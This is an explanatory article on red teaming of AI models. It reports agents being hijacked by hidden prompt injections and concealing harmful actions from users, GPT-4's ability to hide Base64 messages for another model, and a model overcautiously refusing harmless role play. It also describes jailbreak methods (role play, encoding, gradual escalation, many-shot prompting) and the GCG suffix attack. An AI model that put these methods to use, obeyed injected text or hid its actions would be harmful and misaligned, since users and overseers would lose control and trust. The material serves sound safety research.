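# Red teaming of large AI models: how harmful outputs are elicited and how the results are reported

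## What red teaming of an AI model is

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary to find failures. For a large AI model, people or programs try to make it produce outputs its developer meant to prevent, such as hate speech, private data or instructions for a crime. The testers record what worked, and the developer uses the record to fix the model, or the product around it, before others find the same weaknesses. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now commonly do this before a release, and government institutes in the United States and Britain run their own tests.

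### What the testers attack

A chat model begins as a program that predicts how a text continues. Its training text includes harmful material, so at this stage the model can complete a dangerous request as well as an innocent one. Developers then train it further on sample answers and human feedback. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rate the model's outputs, and training adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. If annotators rate a refusal above bomb-making instructions, refusals become more likely. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed list of forbidden topics, and it can fail in situations that the training did not cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites findings that chatbots behave harmfully more often in languages that are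 rare in their training data.

Developers also use adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that make the model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. Red teaming supplies these attacks. Models remain vulnerable despite this training. The same review mentions a crowd-sourcing project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Other protections sit outside the model. Filters screen the user's messages and the model's responses before they are returned. Monitoring systems check a user's conversations for signs of malicious use, and the company can close the account. Developers layer these protections so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next, an approach known as defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a set of layers that includes sealed-off computing environments during research,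 close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protections against misuse once the model is public.

Safeguards are the measures meant to stop harmful outputs, from refusal training to account closure. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests.

### From war games to chatbots

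*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the phrase "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military extended the practice by training officers to challenge the assumptions behind their own side's plans.

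AI developers took the phrase "red teaming" from computer security, and its meaning changed. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Participants tried, for example, to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that events like this led people to associate the phrase with prompting rather than with other attacks on AI systems, such as stealing the model or poisoning its training data. Axios reported in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) that the phrase had also broadened to cover any program that lets users find out which prompts lead to bad outputs, whether or not anyone acts as an adversary.

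Majumdar and his co-authors regret that red teaming has lost the military habit of questioning a plan before anyone carries it out. They argue that a red team should be involved when a company is still deciding whether to build an AI product. Most of the work that developers now publish as red teaming starts much later, with a trained model.

### Official definitions

The *red team* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's computer-security glossary defines a red team as an authorised group of people who imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", and told developers of the largest models to report their red-team results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later texts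 draw on its definition. One of them, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, proposes a stricter version.

| Definition | What is under test | Must testers act as adversaries? | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST glossary | An organisation's security | Yes | The effects of successful attacks, and what works for the defenders |
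| Biden Administration order | An AI system, often in a controlled environment and with its developer's cooperation | Most often, but not always | Harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations, risks of misuse |
| Lieu bill | An AI system, in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions | Yes | The same list, without the mention of discriminatory outputs |

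The differences determine what a company may call red teaming. If staff give a model a thousand ordinary job applications and compare how it treats men and women, the test can qualify under the 2023 order. It doesn't qualify under the glossary, because nobody attacks anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made this point soon after the order appeared, and described the order's term as an umbrella for potentially many kinds of test. The glossary's definition covers a thief breaking into the company's network but not a chatbot insulting a customer. It is also limited to red teaming by people, while much AI red teaming is now automated.

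None of the three texts sets a minimum level of skill, time or access. A company could satisfy any of them with a short exercise by a few employees, so readers learn little from the statement alone that a model "has undergone red teaming". Practitioners also disagree about what red teaming means. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while employees of technology companies described it as more interpretive work that involves assessing responses and human factors. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) have registered a project for a technical specification on red teaming AI systems, with common terms and reporting procedures.

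### Neighbouring kinds of test

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, which makes scores easy to compare. The tasks stay the same however a model responds, whereas a red team can refine an attack that partly succeeds. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such benchmark, an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of its five component tests applies common adversarial techniques, so benchmarks and red teaming can overlap. Gray Swan, the company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, holds public red-teaming contests and routinely uses them as a source of attacks for its own testing, which includes private benchmarks, so an attack that a contestant invents can become a standard test item for later models.

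Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software. Refusals interfere with these tests, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. Red teaming of safeguards tests whether an attacker can get past them and use the model's capabilities.

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to get around the security features of an application or network, and they may succeed without prompting the model. AI companies need these tests too, since a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can use the model without its filters. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that commercial red teams fall far short of the most capable state attackers, and that companies often understaff such exercises or restrict what the team may attack.

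An audit compares an organisation's conduct with a standard. An auditor might check whether a developer ran the tests it committed to in its safety policy. The auditor could use red-team findings as evidence without attacking the model.

### The bare model and the product

A red team can attack a model with no outer safeguards or the complete product that customers use, and the results can differ greatly. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic, safeguards in Fable 5 pass queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, so a test of one product cannot replace a test of the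 other.

Microsoft tested both the raw model and the product when it built Bing Chat on OpenAI's GPT-4. *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of cases from member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the two rounds. In the first, more than 20 specialists in law, security, engineering and other fields explored the model without any added protections from Microsoft, to find as many kinds of failure as they could. In the second, more than 50 specialists attacked the product in weekly sprints during its development. They started with a list of risks from the raw model and found new ones.

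Outer safeguards also work only when the developer or another careful host runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters or monitoring. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) put 1,849 prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. Some of that gap may come from differences in refusal training.

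### Threat models

Testers first have to decide which attacker to imitate. They describe that attacker in a threat model, which covers who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. In a guide to red-teaming tools, CSET compares this choice to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars would give its testers lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about someone talking their way in would give them personnel files but no lockpicks, which would make them look suspicious.

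Suppose a publisher runs a tutoring chatbot that must not reveal the answers to next month's exam. A curious teenager with a phone, a free account and one evening to spend would be pleased to get a single answer. To imitate the teenager, the publisher can have a dozen people without special training try the ordinary chat window for a few hours. A funded group of experts wants the whole answer key to sell, and has engineers, hundreds of accounts, several months and software that can send thousands of variations of a request. To imitate this group, the publisher needs specialists, a computing budget and weeks of testing. It might also exempt the testers from account closure, since the real group would open new accounts.

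The chatbot may pass the teenager's test but fail the experts'. The experts' test is more expensive, but it does not replace the teenager's, because specialists may overlook a blunt request in teenage slang. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the idea mathematically for jailbreaking. Their threat model has three parts, (*s*, *D*, *C*). The success criterion *s* assigns 1 to a response that counts as a failure for a given request and 0 to any other. *D* is a probability distribution over the requests an attacker might make, and *C* lists the conditions, such as resources and information. For the exam chatbot, *s* could be 1 if a response contains a correct answer, *D* would describe which exam questions the attacker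 cares about, and *C* would distinguish the teenager's evening from the experts' months. Two tests with different *C* measure different things even if they use the same model and questions.

The methods testers can use depend most on their access to the model. White-box testers can see the model's internal weights and calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. Black-box testers see only inputs and outputs, like a customer of a commercial chatbot. Developers sometimes give testers more access than an outsider would have. When Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023, staff taught the experts how to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the monitoring and enforcement that protected the public version. Such help lets testers find dangerous knowledge in the model faster, but the results don't show how hard it would be for an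 outsider to get the same answers.

### The course of a campaign

A red team first decides which version of which system to test, and for which harms. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI hypothesized which areas were riskiest and recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry to law, to test them. The team then writes a threat model and decides what will count as a failure. Oathout and colleagues advise agreeing on what counts as a failure before testing starts, because so much legitimate work involves code that could also do damage. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

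Next the developer gives testers access to the model. OpenAI's testers received early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with safeguards under development, so they could see whether fixes had any effect. Testers then write attacks by hand or use a program to generate them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual automated setup, in which one model attacks, a target model responds and a judge model assesses the response. In any campaign, the team uses a person, a written rubric or a model to judge which outputs are harmful, and it often summarizes these judgments as a success rate.

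The developer ranks the findings by risk and repairs what it can, through more training, a new filter or a change of policy. Testers then need to repeat the old attacks and add adaptive ones, which they adjust to the particular defence, because a filter may stop the exact wording a tester used but miss a close variant. They should also retry harmless requests, since a repair can block those by mistake. Finally, the developer reports the results, commonly in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. In practice the order is looser. Microsoft's teams, for example, repeated the cycle of attack, recording and repair every week.

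### What an empty search shows

A successful attack proves that at least one input gets past the safeguards of the tested version of the system, however many other attacks fail. It may not prove that the system is very dangerous. The judge may have mistaken a vague answer for a useful one, and Anthropic's biosecurity work started from the premise that a single alarming output is not enough to cause real-world harm.

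A search that finds no harmful outputs proves far less than one that finds some, because testers can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Suppose they make 1,000 independent attempts of one kind and none works. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^1000, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 0.3%. The test therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a success rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar attempts by the public would produce about 3,000 successes. This bound applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made, so it does not cover an attacker who thinks of a new approach.

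The *International AI Safety Report* also concludes from experience that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The results also depend on who the testers are, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of testing they do. Finding no flaws is still some evidence that a model is safe, and the evidence is stronger when capable testers have searched hard. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, which is good evidence that they were harder to jailbreak with FAR.AI's methods but doesn't prove that they would resist an attacker with better ones.

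## How human testers work

A human tester usually works in a chat window, sending a request, reading the response and rewriting the request until the model gives help that its safeguards should have blocked, or until time runs out. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) call this "interactive prompting" and describe it as the most common form of red teaming for generative AI. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants for the research institute Data & Society, and observed three public events. Interviewees said they turned to red teaming because standard tests work poorly on generative models. A model can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, and whether one of them is harmful often depends on context that a numerical score doesn't capture.

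### Families of manual technique

Most manual attacks belong to one of four families, though testers often combine them.

In role play, the tester asks the model to answer as a character who would not refuse. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic staff got offensive outputs from one of the company's models by asking it to play a malevolent character.

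A tester can disguise a harmful request without changing its goal. The tester may translate or encode the text, replace words that reveal the goal with synonyms, or present the request as research or education.

In gradual escalation, the tester starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several turns, asking for only a little more each time. The model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, so once the conversation has moved closer to the harmful request, the next question seems ordinary in context.

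The fourth family fills a long prompt with examples. If a prompt contains several questions answered in one style, a language model tends to answer the next question in that style too. Developers also use this tendency to try to make models behave better. Ganguli and his co-authors, for example, placed 14 examples of helpful and harmless conversation before the user's messages. An attacker instead invents examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. More examples generally steer a model more strongly, and developers have lengthened the inputs that models accept enough to fit hundreds. Researchers call this attack many-shot jailbreaking.

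### Why the techniques can work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and researchers still use them. One is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its response with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. A refusal rarely comes after cheerful agreement in ordinary text, so the most plausible continuation is the harmful answer.

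The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's original training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. For instance, the model may have learned a text encoding from the web, while its safety training included no encoded requests. It can then understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and his co-authors tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all released by the spring of 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming, tried 30 methods on them, and labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not grade the answers for accuracy. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer.

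| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The request as written | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt from a public website | 75% | 0% |
| Request and answer in encoded text | 34% | 38% |
| Instructions that rule out the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The largest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| Any one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The last row represents an attacker who can keep trying until an attack works. The researchers also tested the three best methods on a second set of 317 requests, which they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

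Some of the comparisons directly support the explanations. When the researchers replaced the cheerful opening phrase with a neutral greeting, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the instructions about refusals, so that the model was free to apologise and decline, the rate fell from 25% to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, while the more capable GPT-4 understood them and often answered. A new ability can therefore bring a new weakness, and the researchers concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem.

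This explanation remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they left multi-turn attacks for later work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and says the causes are still not sufficiently understood.

### Which families have weakened

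Role play became much less effective early on. One role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 75% with GPT-4, and every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, but the training went too far, since the model also refused a harmless request in a role-play prompt. The training did little for Claude's overall resistance because other methods still worked.

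Attacks that use a single ready-made prompt also seem weaker. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had a language model write attacks on five open-weight models. The attacks failed when the researchers sent them once without changes, and so did ready-made persuasion techniques, so the researchers had to let the attacking model revise its attempts. But the attacking model was small, and its limits may explain part of the failure.

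Older tactics also still work, sometimes in new forms. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a competition from late 2025. The most widely successful template, which worked on nine models, presented the conversation as a simulation, a tactic similar to role play. Promises of reward and threats of punishment, which researchers had described well before, were still among the most effective tactics. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers a reason to expect this. A model that resists techniques one at a time may fail when they are combined, because its safety training included nothing like the combination. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023. These results come from different models and kinds of test, so they don't support a ranking of the four families today.

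### Crowdworkers

Developers who want many attacks quickly can hire crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through online marketplaces. In the best-documented case, Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli and colleagues published the attacks and the method.

Anthropic told the workers to hold open-ended conversations and "make the AI behave badly". It gave them a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one subject per conversation, but it did not define harm. After each message, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of catching a failure and produced training data. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

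Each worker attacked one of twelve models without knowing which. Anthropic had built four types in three sizes:

- a plain language model
- the same model with the 14 examples of good behaviour
- a version that generated 16 responses and showed only the two that scored as least harmful
- a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback

On average, the workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. The version that chose from 16 responses was the hardest to attack, though partly because it tended to be evasive. The model trained on human feedback became harder to attack as it grew, according to an automatic harmlessness score, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The 14 examples had looked effective on a fixed set of test prompts, but to the researchers' surprise they made no discernible difference against workers, who could react to the model's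 responses.

Crowdworkers were good at finding common, easily recognised failures, such as discriminatory remarks, insults and incitement to violence. Among the most common kinds of attack, requests for help with lying, cheating and other non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, perhaps because these are subtler. The workers were less good at finding unusual failures. None asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on some code, and none of the released attacks exploit the role-play weakness that staff found in-house.

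The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Anthropic paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers reused a template, changing only a word or two each time. The company also couldn't tell whether a worker knew enough chemistry to judge if a dangerous recipe would work. People disagreed even on ordinary topics. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised the figure to 0.49.

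### Invited experts

Developers invite specialists mainly because they can judge a model's answers. A chemist, for example, can tell whether a recipe would work. OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises the work.

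Staff first choose the areas to test, since they know the model and have seen its early results. They then recruit people whose profession, language, location and background suit those areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and biased depictions of people mattered more. The outside testers can then broaden or refine the list.

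OpenAI also decides which version of the model testers get, and each choice has drawbacks. A model without safeguards shows its capabilities early, but it's harder to use and doesn't behave like the eventual product. A version with some safeguards lets testers see how well refusals work. A version with all the filters is closer to the product but may still lack the monitoring and account enforcement that a real attacker would face. Only the released product has all of these protections, and the public is already using it by the time testers can examine them together.

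Testers looking for unknown risks often get open-ended instructions, while those checking a known risk may get set topics, a threat model and a fixed format for their reports. Some use a programming interface that lets them send many requests automatically. Others use the consumer product or a special page that shows several responses side by side. For each finding, testers usually record the prompt and output, the kind of harm, how serious they think it is and why.

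Experts have found problems that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-4's testers discovered that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, so OpenAI built further tests of whether one model could hide a message for another to read. Testers of DALL-E systems found that they could get around the filter for sexual images by naming things that look similar. In testing, GPT-4o, which can talk, sometimes began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI responded to each discovery with a new test or a stronger safeguard. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists jailbreaks, the planning of real-world attacks, the natural sciences and AI research among the subjects that outside testers covered for the o1 models.

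Human testing is slow and expensive, and its results can go out of date when the developer changes the model. As models improve, judging the danger of an answer also takes more knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues add that early access for outsiders may give a tester an unfair lead in research or business, and may let word of a new jailbreak spread before there is a fix.

They also argue that outside experts make results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. But the experts' independence is limited, because OpenAI selects them, sets the first priorities and decides which version they see. An expert can answer the assigned questions honestly and still have no say over what the company leaves out. The paper itself calls for red teaming to be combined with thresholds set by outsiders.

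### Public events

Public events bring in people a company would be unlikely to recruit. The largest early example was the 2023 DEF CON contest. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. The participants included 220 students from 18 states. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and that winners received a graphics card.

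The tasks covered political misinformation, demographic bias, security breaches and claims that the AI was sentient, among other things. The main result, reported in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, was that contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. The finding about falsehoods is the stronger one. Contestants had fifty minutes, little more than two per task, and held about eight short conversations on average. Failures that appear under those conditions are likely to turn up in everyday use. But the contest provides almost no evidence of how well the chatbots would resist a skilled attacker with a month to work.

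CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes the next year's event, where participants examined a single model and practised reporting its flaws instead of hunting for one-off prompts that worked on many models. They had to find faults that the model's documentation did not already mention, using testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. This is harder for participants, but developers learn more from it than from one odd output.

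Other events have drawn on what particular groups know. Singh and colleagues describe one in which election officials, journalists and researchers compared five models' answers to questions about voting. In November 2024, Singapore's media development authority and the non-profit organisation Humane Intelligence ran a challenge on harmful content specific to the region's cultures and languages. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that they did so because most red teaming had a Western focus. A tester in California can easily miss an insult that Malaysians would recognise. Another public project, Adversarial Nibbler, asked people for innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. One request for people eating certain foods produced racist stereotypes. Such failures matter because users can encounter them without trying to cause them.

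Singh and colleagues value these events as public education, but they object that participants can test only systems that companies have already built and have no influence over what gets built or what counts as harm. Some of the security professionals the researchers interviewed doubted that such exercises should be called red teaming. One said that much of what AI companies call red teaming is a search for ordinary faults that they should have found before release, whereas a red team exists to find things nobody has considered.

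### Paid competitions

Competitions with prize money attract people who are good at getting past models' safeguards and give them weeks to do it. Gray Swan runs the largest ones on its online platform, and two of them concern AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks.

Agents are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, which plain chatbots mostly avoid. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, without ever prompting the model directly. The model receives its user's instructions and this outside material as a single stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

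| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier contest, which the UK AISI sponsored along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Contestants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their rules, for example by leaking one patient's medical records to another. The organizers hid the models' names. An automated judge ruled on each claim immediately, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Contestants won prizes for breaking the most models, for speed and for being first.

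Contestants got every model to produce every kind of forbidden behaviour at least once. Indirect injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The organisers then replayed a set of strong attacks. Most agents, including models that had not been in the contest, broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries.

In the later contest, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and give the user no sign of it in the final response. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden text in a marketing message makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, while a model judged whether the response concealed it.

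Dziemian and colleagues report that success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13 of them. Successes came at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

Attacks also transferred between models, mostly in one direction. The researchers replayed 44 attacks that had worked on Opus, and their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had worked on one of the weakest models never worked on Opus. The simulation template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes, which suggests a general weakness in how models learn to follow instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that an attack on a competitor's model won't work on its own.

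The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, helped design the analysis and receives the contest's data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests show what determined attackers can find, especially in models that already resist well-known attacks. It also stresses that the models differed sharply and that the more capable ones were not always safer.

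Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker often lacks this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. But a more skilled group with the same information could succeed more often. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have made some of them easier to fool. The two contests' rates can't be compared, because the earlier contest counted whole sessions and the later one counted single attempts.

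As in crowdwork, a weakness of competitions is that a few people produce many of the successful attacks. Four of the five most reusable templates in the later contest each came from one person. Prizes for the number of successes also encourage contestants to reuse a template once they have one, and several models began to fail faster soon after someone found a good one. Competitions are therefore a good way to find powerful attacks but a poor way to measure how common each kind of weakness is.

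Gray Swan now holds the contest regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists five further rounds up to August 2026 and announces a three-week public contest against agents set up the way companies deploy them. Developers also offer prizes to test a single safeguard. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one such challenge, which Anthropic ran in February 2025.

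### How instructions shape the findings

Ganguli's crowdworkers had almost no guidance, while Gray Swan's contestants knew the exact action they had to cause. To see how much such differences matter, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways in which instructions vary. They range from a single line to several hundred words, and from category-by-category definitions of harm to no definition at all. Two teams can therefore test the same system for the same harm with almost entirely different instructions.

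The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They started from five real sets of instructions for human testers, including those from Anthropic's crowdwork and from Gray Swan. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. A language model followed each version to write 100 attacks and sent them to five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the results, and 20,812 were usable.

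Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower type, and 17.3% when they also gave a specific example. More detail made attacks on physical safety less successful, perhaps because naming a notorious danger prompts a refusal, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. Attacks succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium ones. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without), and less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without a definition).

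The kind of harm testers tried to elicit affected their success nearly as much as which model they attacked. In the researchers' statistical analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. These factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. A low success rate may therefore reflect the wording of the instructions as well as the safety of the model. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret such a rate without knowing what the testers were told to do.

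It is uncertain how far this applies to people, because all the attackers in the experiment were AI models. A person may ignore a definition that a model follows closely, or ask the organisers what they meant. The results on examples and definitions are also weaker than the rest. The researchers deliberately varied the subject and the level of detail, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from. Another feature of those originals could therefore explain the difference. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker.

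### Testers' welfare

Red teaming can be unpleasant because testers spend hours reading about violence, abuse or self-harm, and some have to provoke racist or sexist text. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares testers with content moderators, journalists and police investigators, for whom long exposure to such material can lead to lasting psychological symptoms and substance abuse. Unlike moderators, who review what other people have written, testers also have to imagine being the abuser and write the messages themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, 2025) therefore looks for protective practices among actors and conflict photographers as well as moderators and mental health professionals.

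Ganguli and colleagues are among the few researchers who have tried to measure directly how the work affects red teamers. They warned workers about the content and encouraged them to choose subjects they could tolerate. Reviewers, who had to read conversations that others had written, could preview a text and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with each other and the research staff. In a survey, reviewers reported low levels of negative emotion, and many of the people involved said they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional, and anyone who found the task upsetting could stop, so those who suffered most may be missing from the results.

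Testers' working conditions also depend on how they are employed. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) notes that testers range from security specialists to crowdworkers in many countries, and that the hazards are likely to vary just as widely. A salaried expert can usually ask for a different assignment, while a crowdworker who skips a disturbing task may lose the pay for it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, and warn that the harm may be greater for testers from marginalised groups, who may have to elicit abuse aimed at people like themselves.

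Automation reduces the number of people who must write attacks, but someone still has to check what the attacks produce. Feffer and his co-authors used only automated attackers, and they report reading accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the outputs.

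## Automated attacks that search over text

A program can revise a prompt by search instead of human judgement. It changes part of the text, scores the result, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this thousands of times. Nobody has to understand why a change works, but the score must improve as the model gets closer to complying. Which scores the program can use depends on the tester's access to the model.

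### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known white-box method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends a suffix, a short string of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), to the unchanged harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing and repeating the request. The harmful answer is then the most natural continuation, as with the cheerful opening phrase that Wei and colleagues tested by hand.

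Zou and colleagues chose this target because a search for one specific harmful text would ignore every other answer that would count as a success, and the suffix would fit only one request. They also avoided targeting only a first word such as "sure", because the search might then find a suffix that makes the model drop the request and agree to tell a joke instead.

The score is a loss, which the search tries to lower. If *x* is the whole prompt, suffix included, and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the agreeing opening, the loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

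*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − …

Suppose the opening has three tokens, and with the current suffix the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, each given the tokens before it. The whole opening has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.61. The program then swaps one token of the suffix, and the probabilities become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.04 and the loss falls to 3.22, so the program keeps the swap. The opening would still appear in only one reply in 25, so the search continues.

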